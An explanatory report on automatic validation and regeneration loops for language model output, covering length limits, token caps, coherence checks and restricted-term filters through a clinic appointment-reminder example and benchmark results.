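# Automatic Validation and Regeneration of Language Model Outputs: Length Limits, Coherence Checks and Restricted-Term Filters

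## What a validation and regeneration loop does

Automatic validation and regeneration is a way to control the text that a language model writes inside an application. Before anyone reads the text, ordinary software outside the model checks it against rules, such as a maximum length or a list of forbidden words. If the text breaks a rule, the software asks the model for a new version and checks again. Developers use the method in customer-service chatbots, programs that pull data out of documents, and services that write to patients.

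A validation and regeneration loop is a kind of guardrail. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. In this report, a guardrail is any mechanism outside the model that inspects or restricts its input or output. A check is a test that accepts or rejects a generated text, which toolkits call a validator.

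### Tokens and sampling

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the lengthened text, until the pick is a special end marker or the text reaches a limit that the developer set. The probability of a whole text is the product of its steps:

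P(x₁ … xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The pick is usually a random draw weighted by these probabilities, called sampling. Suppose that after "Your appointment is on" the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.6, "12" a probability of 0.3 and "the" a probability of 0.1. About three runs in ten will continue with "12". Each draw also changes the probabilities of everything after it, so one early difference can lead to a quite different message.

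A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The three numbers above become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. At T = 0 the program always takes the most likely token, so in principle one prompt gives one text, but in practice the results can vary. Rajpal (2023) reported in a conference talk, *Trust, but Verify*, that five runs of the same evaluation at temperature zero, with no setting changed, gave five different sets of scores. One known cause is rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens comes out ahead.

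Rajpal compares a language model with a database. A database query for what a customer spent last month returns the stored figure every time, and other software can rely on that. A model gives no such guarantee. Making its output perfectly repeatable would not provide one, because the model could repeat a text that breaks the rules.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a guarantee

Asking a model for a short message makes short outputs more likely but does not rule out long ones. For example, the prompt published in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* tells the model to be "concise (preferably under 150 characters)". The model takes this instruction into account along with the rest of its input, but no step of the procedure above counts the characters in the output and compares the total with the requested length.

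How often a model breaks a rule depends heavily on the rule. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing tasks with rules that a program can verify, using 480 tasks of each kind. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, met the rules in 96.5% of first drafts when the task combined a set number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length, but in 5.2% when the task required an exact number of words and certain phrases. A ceiling of 300 characters is easier to meet than an exact count, since a model can stay well below it. Even at a failure rate of 3.5%, though, a service that sends 10,000 messages a day would send 350 faulty ones.

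Models have more trouble following simple rules when several apply at once. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) combined simple instructions, such as a 50-word maximum or a ban on the word "however". Three models' compliance rate fell from about 0.96 to between 0.20 and 0.60, at temperature zero. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread one to three format rules over conversations of four to ten user turns, and kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight tries. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every rule on 48.4% of these tasks. For most models, the pass rate with three rules was about a third of the rate with one. Longer conversations made no detectable difference, so forgetting does not seem to be the cause.

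Both tests are deliberately hard, unlike a clinic's reminder. Newer models also break instructions in more ordinary work, though far less often. *MultiVerse* (2026) added behavioral instructions to tasks for AI agents and sorted the violations by type. For instructions on when to ask for clarification, the most compliant model, GPT 6 Astra, had a violation rate of 1.1%. For instructions on which procedure to follow, the lowest rate of any model was 10.0%.

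### The loop in five steps

A validation and regeneration loop checks each output against the constraints. If an output violates one, the loop gives the model that output and the broken rule, and the model generates again. Rajpal credits this description to Alex Graveley, the creator of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. As a program, the loop has five steps.

1. Generate. The software sends the prompt to the model and receives a complete text.
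2. Check. The software runs every check on the text. A rule-based check is explicit code, such as a word count or a list lookup, and gives the same verdict on the same text every time. Other checks call a second trained model, for instance a guard classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe.
3. Accept or reject. The software releases the text only if every check passes.
4. Try again. The software can draw a new text from the same prompt, which is regeneration in the strict sense and relies on sampling to produce something different. Or it can send the rejected text back with a statement of what failed. That is revision with feedback, and toolkits call it a reask. Either way the new text returns to step 2.
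5. Fall back. Once the loop has used up its attempt budget, the maximum number of texts it may generate for one request, the user gets a fallback such as a prewritten reply, an error or a person.

Step 3 combines the checks with a logical "and", so a single failure is enough to hold a text back. Jiang and colleagues write this as a product of functions c(y), one for each constraint, which equal 1 if text y satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. The text succeeds only if the product is 1.

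*Validating Outputs*, a tutorial from the language model developer Cohere, walks through one pass of the loop. The model has to turn a doctor's note into a record with fixed fields, and the field for the affected body part allows only Head, Face, Neck or Chest. The model wrote "Face & Head", which the check rejected. The software then prompted the model again with the faulty record and an error message listing the allowed values. The model answered "Face", which passed. The doctor's note describes a rash on the face and hair, so the accepted record is valid but less complete than the rejected one.

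### Origin of the pattern

The toolkit in that tutorial is Guardrails AI, an early implementation of the loop that is still widely used. In a May 2023 interview, Latent Space's *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*, its creator Shreya Rajpal recalled that when she built applications at the end of 2022, she could control the model only through the prompt, and even wrote instructions in capitals with exclamation marks. Her toolkit, released in 2023, let developers write requirements in a markup language called RAIL. Code then tested each output against them and, if the developer wished, prompted the model again. By February 2024, developers were downloading Guardrails AI more than 10,000 times a month, according to a company announcement carried by TMCnet (2024). Another early toolkit came from NVIDIA. *NeMo Guardrails*, by Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, presents it as a way to add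 programmable rules to conversational systems, such as avoiding a topic or following a set dialogue path. NVIDIA now documents how to run Guardrails AI's validators inside NeMo Guardrails and block text that fails them. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes NeMo Guardrails as a component of a general enterprise platform. General programming frameworks have also adopted the same mechanism. LangChain4j, a Java library for building applications on language models, has output guardrails that can retry or reprompt the model, and OpenAI's *Quickstart* introduces a package that replaces the company's ordinary client software and validates inputs and outputs automatically.

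### A running example: appointment reminders

A clinic might use a model to write text-message reminders. The prompt contains the patient's first name, the date, time and room of the appointment, any preparation the clinic requires, and a telephone number. It also tells the model to use at most 300 characters, mention no diagnosis, and avoid every word on a restricted list.

Three checks stand between the model and the patient. The length check counts characters. The restricted-term check looks the text up in a list with two parts, names of medical conditions and words about drugs and treatment. The coherence check tests whether the text reads as one complete message. This text passes all three, at 170 characters:

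> Hello Maria, this is Northfield Clinic. You have an appointment on Tuesday 12 May at 10:30 in Room 4. Please do not eat after midnight. To change the time, call 555-0142.

The texts in the table each fail one check. Where the table gives a single sentence, the rest of the message is as above.

| Check | Text that fails | What the check protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Hello Maria, this is Northfield Clinic. We are writing to remind you that you have an appointment with us on Tuesday 12 May at 10:30 in Room 4. So that everything can go smoothly on the day, we would kindly ask you not to eat anything after midnight. If for any reason you find that you need to change the time of your visit, please call our friendly front desk team on 555-0142. (379 characters) | A message that does not fit the screen |
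| Restricted terms: conditions | Your diabetes check-up is on Tuesday 12 May at 10:30 in Room 4. | Disclosure of a diagnosis to whoever sees the phone |
| Restricted terms: treatment | Please do not eat after midnight and skip your morning dose. | Medical advice that no clinician gave |
| Coherence | Hello Maria, this is Northfield Clinic. You have an appointment on Tuesday 12 May at. Please do not eat after Room 4, call to change, call to change, call to change. | A garbled message that the patient cannot use |

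The concern about disclosure comes from practice. *Text message reminders for visit adherence among non-communicable disease patients in Haiti* describes a hospital that put patients' names in its reminders but left out further details of the appointment because many patients there share phones. However, *Preferences for Personalized Text Message Appointment Reminders Among Outpatients* lists explicit appointment details among the principles of a good reminder, along with plain language, a neutral tone and a clear sender. As a compromise, the imaginary clinic gives the time and place but not the reason for the visit.

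The restricted-term check serves safety aims. A patient who skips a dose because a text message said to may come to harm, and nobody can take back a disclosed diagnosis. The length check serves a product aim, since a 310-character message is a nuisance at worst. The coherence check falls in between, because a garbled greeting only looks bad, but a garbled fasting instruction could spoil a medical procedure. These differences matter when the loop runs out of attempts. The clinic could reasonably send a slightly long reminder, but it should never send one that names a condition, so it needs a safe fallback, most simply a fixed template. The telemedicine service in *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system* uses templates for all its messages, after review by clinicians, because of concerns about the reliability of free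 generation.

The clinic has to sort the aims of its checks itself, because a toolkit's categories won't do this for it. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub*, a catalogue of 65 ready-made validators, groups them under eight kinds of risk, none of which is harm to a patient. It lists the text-length validator under "Formatting", the banned-word validator under "Brand risk" and the drug-name validator under "Etiquette".

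### False accepts and false rejects

A check can be wrong in two ways, and they have very different consequences.

| | The check accepts the text | The check rejects the text |
|---|---|---|
| The text is acceptable | Correct accept | False reject |
| The text is faulty | False accept | Correct reject |

"Acceptable" and "faulty" here describe whether a reminder does what the clinic wants, which is more than the rules state. A program can count characters and find listed words without error, but the checks still make mistakes because each rule stands in for something harder to measure. If the list of conditions includes "cold", the check rejects "If it is cold, please wait inside", which is a false reject. If the clinic's record has the appointment at 10:30 and the model writes 11:30, the message is short, contains no listed word and reads well, so it passes all three checks. This is a false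 accept.

A false reject leads to another call to the model and a short delay, or at worst the fallback, and the patient may never notice. A false accept goes to the patient, and no later step corrects it because the loop stops at the first text that passes. Adding words to the restricted list reduces one kind of false accept but causes more false rejects, and no word list, however long, would catch the wrong hour.

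Catching this error requires a check that compares the text with its source. *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* describes such a check in an assistant for patients recovering from surgery. A model drafts each answer from three retrieved passages, and the software releases the draft only if every sentence agrees closely with those passages and a further screen finds no invented numbers or unsupported references. The clinic could use a simpler check that compares the time in each reminder with the time in its appointment book.

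## Length limits

Length is the easiest property to control because software can check it with only the text and a way to count it, whereas checking the appointment time requires access to the clinic's records. Developers can control length at three points.

Developers can state a length in the prompt before generation, apply a token cap during generation, and check the output's length afterward. A token cap is a maximum number of tokens, after which the program that runs the model stops generating, even in the middle of a sentence.

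The cap and the check each provide a guarantee that the instruction in the prompt does not. The cap prevents any text from exceeding a set length, but it may leave the text incomplete. The check holds back texts that are too long without changing them, and each one it holds back requires another attempt. For the clinic's 300-character reminders, a cap of 200 tokens would be far more than an English message needs, so it would take effect only if the model failed to stop by itself.

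### What a token cap can remove

The model receives no notice of the cap, so it cannot wrap up in time, and the cap removes whatever stands at the end. Suppose the model puts the fasting instruction last:

> Hello Maria, this is Northfield Clinic. You have an appointment on Tuesday 12 May at 10:30 in Room 4. To change the time, call 555-0142. Please do not eat after midnight.

Suppose also that the developer has set the cap too low, and generation stops after the telephone number. The patient then receives this:

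> Hello Maria, this is Northfield Clinic. You have an appointment on Tuesday 12 May at 10:30 in Room 4. To change the time, call 555-0142.

The message passes all three of the clinic's checks because it has 136 characters, contains no restricted term and reads as a complete text. But Maria may still eat breakfast before a procedure that requires an empty stomach. Trimming an overlong text after generation carries the same risk.

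A reader can't detect the cut from the shortened message alone, but the program that ran the model records it. Commercial interfaces usually return a reason for stopping along with the text. In OpenAI's chat completions interface, the value is "stop" when the model ended the text itself and "length" when the cap cut it off. An application can treat "length" as a failed check and discard the text. Reasoning models need a higher cap because the hidden reasoning they write before answering usually counts toward it and can use it up before the answer begins.

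If there is no stop reason, software can check whether the output ends without punctuation. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) used this check in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, a study of models that comment on photographs. Their main prompt asked for 50 to 150 words, and a cap stopped generation at 200 tokens, or roughly 175 to 190 words. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, a small open model, left 92.1% of its comments without end punctuation, and two other small models left 37.5% and 21.2%. These models had mostly not kept to the word range and had reached the cap. However, the check would miss the cut in Maria's message, which falls between two sentences, and would wrongly flag a complete message that ends in a bare telephone number.

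### Characters, words and tokens

A limit of 300 means little without a unit. The sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing." has 12 words and 60 characters, counting spaces and punctuation. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran it through many models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens, and got between 15 and 18 tokens, with 16 for GPT-5.

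Two rules of thumb, four characters or three-quarters of a word per token, work well for that sentence but fail for other material. Roberts and colleagues found that English words drawn at random from a large dictionary database averaged only 0.35 to 0.45 words per token, because tokenizers split rare words into several pieces. Tokenizers are likely to split medical vocabulary in the same way. The ratio also varies between models. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual ability, reports that Claude 4.7 and 4.8 average 3.1 characters of English per token, while other model families average about 4.2 to 4.8. At those rates, a 300-character reminder takes about 97 tokens with the Claude models and 63 to 71 with the others. If the clinic had set an 80-token cap for one of the other models and then switched to Claude, the cap would start cutting off messages that the length check allows.

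A token cap allows fewer words in some other languages than in English. *The African Language Tax* (2026) gives the average number of tokens per word for OpenAI's o200k tokenizer as 1.22 in English, 1.44 in French and 2.26 in Yoruba, a language of West Africa. A 100-token cap therefore fits about 82 English words, 69 French words or 44 Yoruba words. *M-GATE* found that, with the least suitable tokenizers, a text in Khmer, the language of Cambodia, took up to 13 times as many tokens as a similar English text. A cap well above the length of an English message can therefore cut off most of a similar message in a language like Khmer.

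Counting words is no more reliable across languages. "Please do not eat after midnight." has six words and 33 characters. A Chinese version, 午夜后请勿进食。, has eight characters and no spaces, so a program that splits text at spaces counts it as one word. Even in English, the count depends on the program. Maria's original reminder has 31 words if the program splits at spaces, but 33 if it counts every unbroken run of letters and digits, because "10:30" and "555-0142" each count as two words.

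Characters also need a definition, although they seem to be the safest unit. Roberts and colleagues count Unicode code points, the numbered entries in the international character standard. The woman health worker emoji appears as one symbol but consists of four code points and takes up 13 bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding.

In *Behavioral Nudging With Generative AI for Content Development*, Harrison, Lapteva and Bibin (2024) aimed for text messages of 160 characters from the basic GSM-7 alphabet, which fit into one message on any mobile phone. A longer text is split into linked messages, so a 300-character reminder needs two. If the model writes a single curly apostrophe, which GSM-7 lacks, the whole text needs a bulkier encoding and the same reminder takes five messages. A validator for text messages should therefore check which characters the text contains as well as how many.

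### How closely models follow a stated length

In a 2024 study, Harrison and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write messages encouraging people with type 2 diabetes to take their medication. They requested 25 messages for each of 46 techniques from behavioral science. Of the 1,150 results, 1,034 (89.9%) had at most 160 characters, and the average was 119. The prompt asked for "super short" messages and mentioned that space was limited, but it gave no number, so this result is little evidence of how well the model could follow a numeric limit. The other 116 messages were longer than 160 characters, which shows why message lengths need to be checked when the instruction is vague. The researchers ran the model at temperature zero and noted that a higher temperature and repeated queries might give better results.

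A much larger test followed in May 2025. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, took 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese and combined each with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of instruction: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". This gave 10,800 test cases, which they ran on 26 models. For Chinese they counted characters instead of words. They measured each output by its length deviation:

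LD = (output length − required length) / required length

A 110-word answer to a request for 100 words has a deviation of +0.1, and a 90-word answer has −0.1. Positive and negative deviations would cancel out in an average, so the researchers also converted each one into a score from 0 to 100. For "equal to" instructions the formula is:

score = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the text is too short, and 100 × e^(−2 × LD) otherwise

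The 110-word answer scores 82 and the 90-word answer scores 61. Zhang and colleagues penalized long texts less than short ones because a reader can delete the surplus. The clinic has the opposite need, since it can send a short reminder but must reject one that is a single character too long.

The models did far better with a ceiling than with an exact target.

| Model | Score for "equal to" | Score for "at most" |
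|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.0 | 96.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55.4 | 96.8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 49.1 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 38.1 | 82.3 |

When asked for a length "equal to" a target, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. When asked for "at most" a given length, 19 scored above 90. Much of the gap arises because any length up to the limit satisfies "at most", while only one length satisfies "equal to". Long targets were the hardest. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored above 40, and some stopped early or declined the task. Nearly all models also did worse in Chinese than in English, and most tended to write too much in Chinese.

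These scores are now out of date. In the photograph study, which appeared in 2026, GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemma-4-31B stayed within 50 to 150 words in 100.0% of 3,681 comments each, and the longest comment from any of them had 152 words. The small models ranged from 46.6% to 91.3%. Every violation was a comment that was too long. Strong models can thus almost always keep to a maximum or a broad range, at least when the prompt contains few other rules. They cannot yet reliably hit exact targets in a single draft, as the tests by Jiang and colleagues showed, but capable models reach most such targets after several revisions with feedback.

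Long lists of other rules are also still a problem. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) included a word range in prompts with 10 to 160 rules, most of which required or banned particular words. With 80 rules or more, none of the five models tested produced a response that followed all of them. This result covers the whole list, not just length, but it is a reason to keep the length check even with a strong model.

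The photograph study suggests that developers can reduce overlong outputs by setting a lower limit in the prompt than in the check. The clinic, for example, could ask for 250 characters and still accept 300. In the study, models that stayed within the 50-to-150-word range averaged 101 to 122 words, while the human critics averaged 54. When the researchers narrowed the range to 30 to 60 words, the averages for two of the large models fell to 48 and 49.

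### Why models miscount

A model receives each token as a number, and the number for "midnight" does not show that the word has eight letters. Any information the model has about length comes from training.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, compares the total with the width of earlier lines and estimates whether the next word will fit. The count is approximate. Simple classifiers trained to read it from the model's internal activity had a typical error of five characters. Some internal signals respond to a range of positions, such as 35 to 55 characters, and these ranges widen as the line gets longer. Such an estimate is good enough to stay well below a limit but not to hit an exact number.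 It also covers only single lines of up to 150 characters, not the length of a whole answer.

Tokens alone do not explain the errors, however. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested how well models count the items in a list. Every model was more accurate on lists of random strings than on the comparison lists, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though each random string takes about four times as many tokens as a comparison item. Some errors looked like a bias toward certain answers. For example, one model answered "12" in 85% of cases when given 11 items. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested five small models and ruled out that they miscount because they overlook parts of a repetitive list. Their attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, was spread equally widely when they counted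 correctly and when they failed. The paper locates the problem between the model's internal representations and the number it writes.

Models also misreport the length of their own writing. In another part of LIFEBench, Zhang and colleagues told models to add a word count to each answer, then checked it against the true count. When the limit was short, models tended to write too much and report too little. When it was long, they did the reverse. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported the number in the instruction even when its text had a different length. Developers should therefore never use a model's own word count to check length, since one line of code gives the right number.

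Training can improve a model's estimate of length. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) rewarded four small models for coming close to a target length and also trained them to count the words in texts they had just written. The models' scores on three length benchmarks rose by about 21 points on average, while general ability fell by 1.45 points. The gain supports the researchers' view that a poor sense of length is part of the problem. Their stronger claim, that models have no internal representation of length, is hard to reconcile with the line counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

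### Countdown markers

Another solution is to put a counter into the text. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, published such a prompt in August 2025. It tells the model to write a number before every word, counting down from the required length, and to stop at zero. Using round brackets for the markers, a six-word instruction would look like this:

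> (6) Please (5) do (4) not (3) eat (2) after (1) midnight. (0)

Software then deletes the markers. The method works because the model no longer has to estimate how much it has written. It only has to continue a visible countdown and stop at zero.

Xie and Lee first requested texts of 1 to 1,000 words on any subject. GPT-4.1 produced the exact length in 1.9% of cases with an ordinary instruction and in 94.2% with countdown markers. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 0.7% to 86.8%, and the small model Qwen3-8B from 0.6% to 72.1%. OpenAI's o4-mini improved less, from 41.6% to 51.2%, and its average error grew twelvefold because it sometimes refused the task or stopped after a few markers.

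The paper's figures for more varied tasks conflict. It gives GPT-4.1's exact-match rate as 96.3% in one place and 74.9% in another, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary prompt. Its summary says the method preserves quality, but a model judge rated GPT-4.1's answers almost a full point lower when the method was used. Having the model write a free draft before the version with markers recovered much of that loss, but only 66.9% of those answers had the exact length. The markers add at least one token per word, so a token cap has to leave room for them. The clinic needs a character limit, not an exact word count, so an ordinary instruction and a check are simpler.

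### What a length limit does for safety

Without a length limit, a model that gets stuck repeating itself could continue for thousands of words, adding to the application's costs. The cap stops the output, and the length check keeps it from reaching the patient. The coherence check has to catch repetitions short enough to stay under both limits.

Shorter texts also contain fewer statements that could be false. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested this effect by prompting a system that looks up documents before it writes to give concise, neutral or detailed answers to 50 questions. A model judge then flagged statements that the documents did not support. Concise answers had fewer flagged statements, but only because they contained fewer statements overall. Relative to the amount of content, the detailed answers contained more supported statements. A length limit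 thus reduces the number of errors without making each statement more reliable.

The length limit also does not affect the content of the remaining statements. One of the diabetes messages is 84 characters long, about half the limit, and advises patients to take their medication "with a meal or snack to help prevent any stomach upset". The advice suits metformin, the most common diabetes drug, but is wrong for semaglutide tablets, which patients have to take on an empty stomach. Harrison and colleagues planned to have experts review the messages before anyone used them.

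A tight limit can cause harm if the model meets it by cutting a qualification or a warning. Suppose the clinic lowers its limit to 160 characters, so that Maria's 170-character reminder fails. The model could shorten the text to 159 characters by writing "Hi" for "Hello", "Tue" for "Tuesday" and "Your appointment is on" for "You have an appointment on". But the length check would also accept a 136-character version that leaves out the fasting instruction.

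The closest measurement of this effect comes from question answering. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions based partly on satire and false rumors, using both neutral instructions and instructions such as "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity significantly weakened resistance to misinformation in 11 of the models, by up to 20%. The paper suggests that a short answer leaves no room for the explanation needed to reject a false premise. The size of the effect can't be applied to reminders, because the study tested models from 2025 or earlier and counted false answers, not missing warnings.

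Brevity hurts some models and tasks more than others. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that requests for short answers can change which models perform best. The requests shortened large models' answers by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, and small models' answers by 15%. A developer who tightens a limit therefore has to test the effect on the specific model and messages involved.

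To protect the fasting instruction more directly, the clinic can set the length limit to fit the longest message a patient might need and prompt the model to put any preparation instructions before the telephone number. It can also add a rule-based check that rejects a reminder without the words "do not eat" whenever the appointment record lists fasting.

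## Restricted-term filtering

A restricted-term filter rejects any text that contains an entry from a list. The lookup is simple and fast, but the developer has to decide what counts as an occurrence. For example, if a clinic filters its reminders for the term "diabetes", a reminder might contain "Diabetes", "diabetic" or "blood sugar". A strict matching rule misses some of these, and a loose one also matches harmless words.

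### How a filter finds a term

The filter first normalizes the text so that differences in appearance do not hide a match. It usually changes all letters to lower case and reduces line breaks and repeated spaces to single spaces. Unicode normalization then replaces variant characters with standard ones. For example, text copied from a PDF sometimes has a single joined character for the letters "fl", and the filter would not find "flu" without this step. However, Unicode normalization does not change the curly apostrophe in "Crohn’s disease", so a list entry typed with a straight apostrophe will not match unless the developer adds a replacement rule.

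Next, the filter splits the text into words (not the model's tokens), usually at spaces and punctuation. If it also splits at hyphens, "flu-like" becomes two words and matches the entry "flu". For an entry of several words, such as "blood pressure", the filter looks for those words in sequence.

The filter then compares the words with the list. The strictest rule accepts only whole words as matches. *Denied words*, a help page for a chatbot platform, explains that the entry "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "Cryptography" or "encrypt". Amazon's cloud service also uses exact matching, as AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes, and applies it to both prompts and responses. Other tools offer looser rules:

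- **Part of a word.** The filter looks for the listed characters anywhere, even inside a longer word. Protect AI's *Ban Substrings*, part of a security company's toolkit, lets developers choose between this rule and whole words.
- **Pattern.** The developer describes a set of strings with a regular expression. The expression `\d+ ?mg`, for example, means one or more digits, an optional space and "mg", so it finds "500 mg" and "20mg" whatever the drug. OpenSearch's *Configuring model guardrails* offers both word lists and regular expressions.
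- **Stem.** The filter removes grammatical endings before it compares words. A common algorithm, the Porter stemmer, reduces both "diabetes" and "diabetic" to "diabet".
- **Approximate spelling.** The filter allows a limited edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The default limit in Guardrails AI's *Ban List*, a validator meant to stop internal code names from leaking, is one edit. "Code name" is one edit from "codename" because it has one extra space.

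### Six sentences and one list

Suppose the clinic's list consists of "diabetes", "dose" and "flu". The table shows the results of applying three matching rules to six sentences that a model might put in a reminder.

| Sentence | Should the clinic send it? | Whole word | Part of a word | Stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your diabetes check-up is on Tuesday 12 May at 10:30. | No | Correct reject | Correct reject | Correct reject |
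| Our diabetic clinic expects you on Tuesday 12 May at 10:30. | No | False accept | False accept | Correct reject |
| Your blood sugar check-up is on Tuesday 12 May at 10:30. | No | False accept | False accept | False accept |
| Please drink only clear fluids after midnight. | Yes | Correct accept | False reject | Correct accept |
| Room 4 is past the poster that reads "Stop the flu". | Yes | False reject | False reject | False reject |
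| Never change a dose because of a text message. | Yes | False reject | False reject | False reject |

Whole-word matching gets two of the six sentences right, part-word matching gets one, and stemming gets three. The sentences are deliberately awkward, so these counts are not estimates of error rates for ordinary reminders.

All three rules fail on the last two sentences and on the paraphrase "blood sugar". The filter compares strings of characters, so it treats a warning against changing a dose the same as advice to change one, and a quotation from a poster the same as a diagnosis. The clinic could add "blood sugar" to the list, but "Please bring your glucose meter" would still pass. Lists also do not stop people who try to evade them.

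Each looser rule catches more faulty texts and also rejects more harmless ones.

| Looser rule | What it also catches | What it also rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a word | "overdose" and "doses", from "dose" | "fluids", from "flu" |
| Stem | "diabetic", from "diabetes" | "general", if the list includes "generic" |
| One edit | "diabetis", from "diabetes" | "nose", from "dose" |
| Two edits | "diabetic", from "diabetes" | "you", from "flu" |

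The original Porter stemmer reduces "general" and "generic" to the same stem, "gener", so a list with "generic" would block "For general questions, call 555-0142". Allowing two edits is much worse, because the filter would reject Maria's original reminder, which contains "You have an appointment", and almost every other reminder. Short entries cause most of these false matches, because two edits replace most of a three-letter word. A developer can allow no edits for short entries and one or two for long ones. Language models rarely misspell common words, so the clinic would gain little from approximate matching.

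Patterns can also make a rule narrower. The clinic could reject "dose" only when "skip", "stop" or "double" comes shortly before it. The warning in the last sentence would then pass, but so would "Take half a dose on the day". "Never skip a dose because of a text message" would still fail, because the pattern doesn't check for "never".

Some false rejects recur in every draft. If the clinic's list includes "cold" and its address is on Cold Spring Road, every reminder that gives the address will fail. The loop will use all its attempts and send the fallback each time.

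### The competitor-name check

Companies often want to keep competitors' names out of their chatbots' answers. These names are harder to match than medical terms because some are also ordinary words and many have several forms. In an example for Guardrails AI's *Competitor Check*, with "Apple" and "Samsung" on the list, the check accepts "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" and rejects "Apple just released a new iPhone". A filter that lowercases all text could not tell these two uses apart by the word alone.

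A developer can build such a check as a cascade, in which cheap tests run first and more expensive ones run only if the cheap ones find nothing:

1. Search the text for each name on the list. If one appears, reject the text.
2. Otherwise, run a named entity recognition model, a small trained model that marks the names of people, places and organizations in a text.
3. Convert each marked name and each listed competitor into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. Reject the text if any pair is more similar than a set threshold.

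A common measure for the third step is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, it is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a as a vector. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

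The third step can catch a name that is missing from the list. If the list contains only "JPMorgan" and the model writes "JPMC", the first step finds nothing. The second step marks "JPMC" as a name, and the third rejects it if its embedding is close enough to that of "JPMorgan". A lower similarity threshold catches more such variants but also rejects more unrelated companies with similar names.

The order of the steps also affects the errors. Searching the list first causes more false rejects. For example, a search that ignores capitalization rejects the proverb about the apple before the recognition model has run. Protect AI's *Ban Competitors Scanner* instead first uses a recognition model to pick out organizations, then compares them with the list. The proverb should pass, since its apple is not an organization. But this order causes more false accepts, because the scanner never checks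 the list for a competitor that the recognition model overlooks.

A restricted-term filter depends on a complete list. Guardrails AI's *Check if a competitor is named* runs a competitor-name validator on a paragraph about banks, with the option to repair the text instead of rejecting it. The validator replaced Acorns, Citigroup, Citi and JP Morgan with the placeholder "[COMPETITOR]" but left HSBC and Santander in place because they were not on the list. According to the documentation, users should list all common variations of each name.

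The example list is also missing a comma between "Chase" and "M1 Finance". Python joins adjacent strings, so the list contains "ChaseM1 Finance" instead of the two intended names. Python reports no error, and the sample text mentions neither company, so the test run does not reveal the problem. A developer can catch such mistakes by checking that the finished filter rejects every intended name.

The repaired paragraph also shows that text can pass the validator and still be unfit to publish. Its last sentence lists "[COMPETITOR], [COMPETITOR], HSBC, [COMPETITOR], and Santander" as companies that reshaped finance.

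### When a name filter blocks ordinary answers

In November 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT found that it could not write the name David Mayer. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, ChatGPT stopped partway through its answer, removed the text already on the screen and displayed an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

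Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behavior to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's developer interface, which suggests the block was in the ChatGPT application, not the model. Other blocked names included Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

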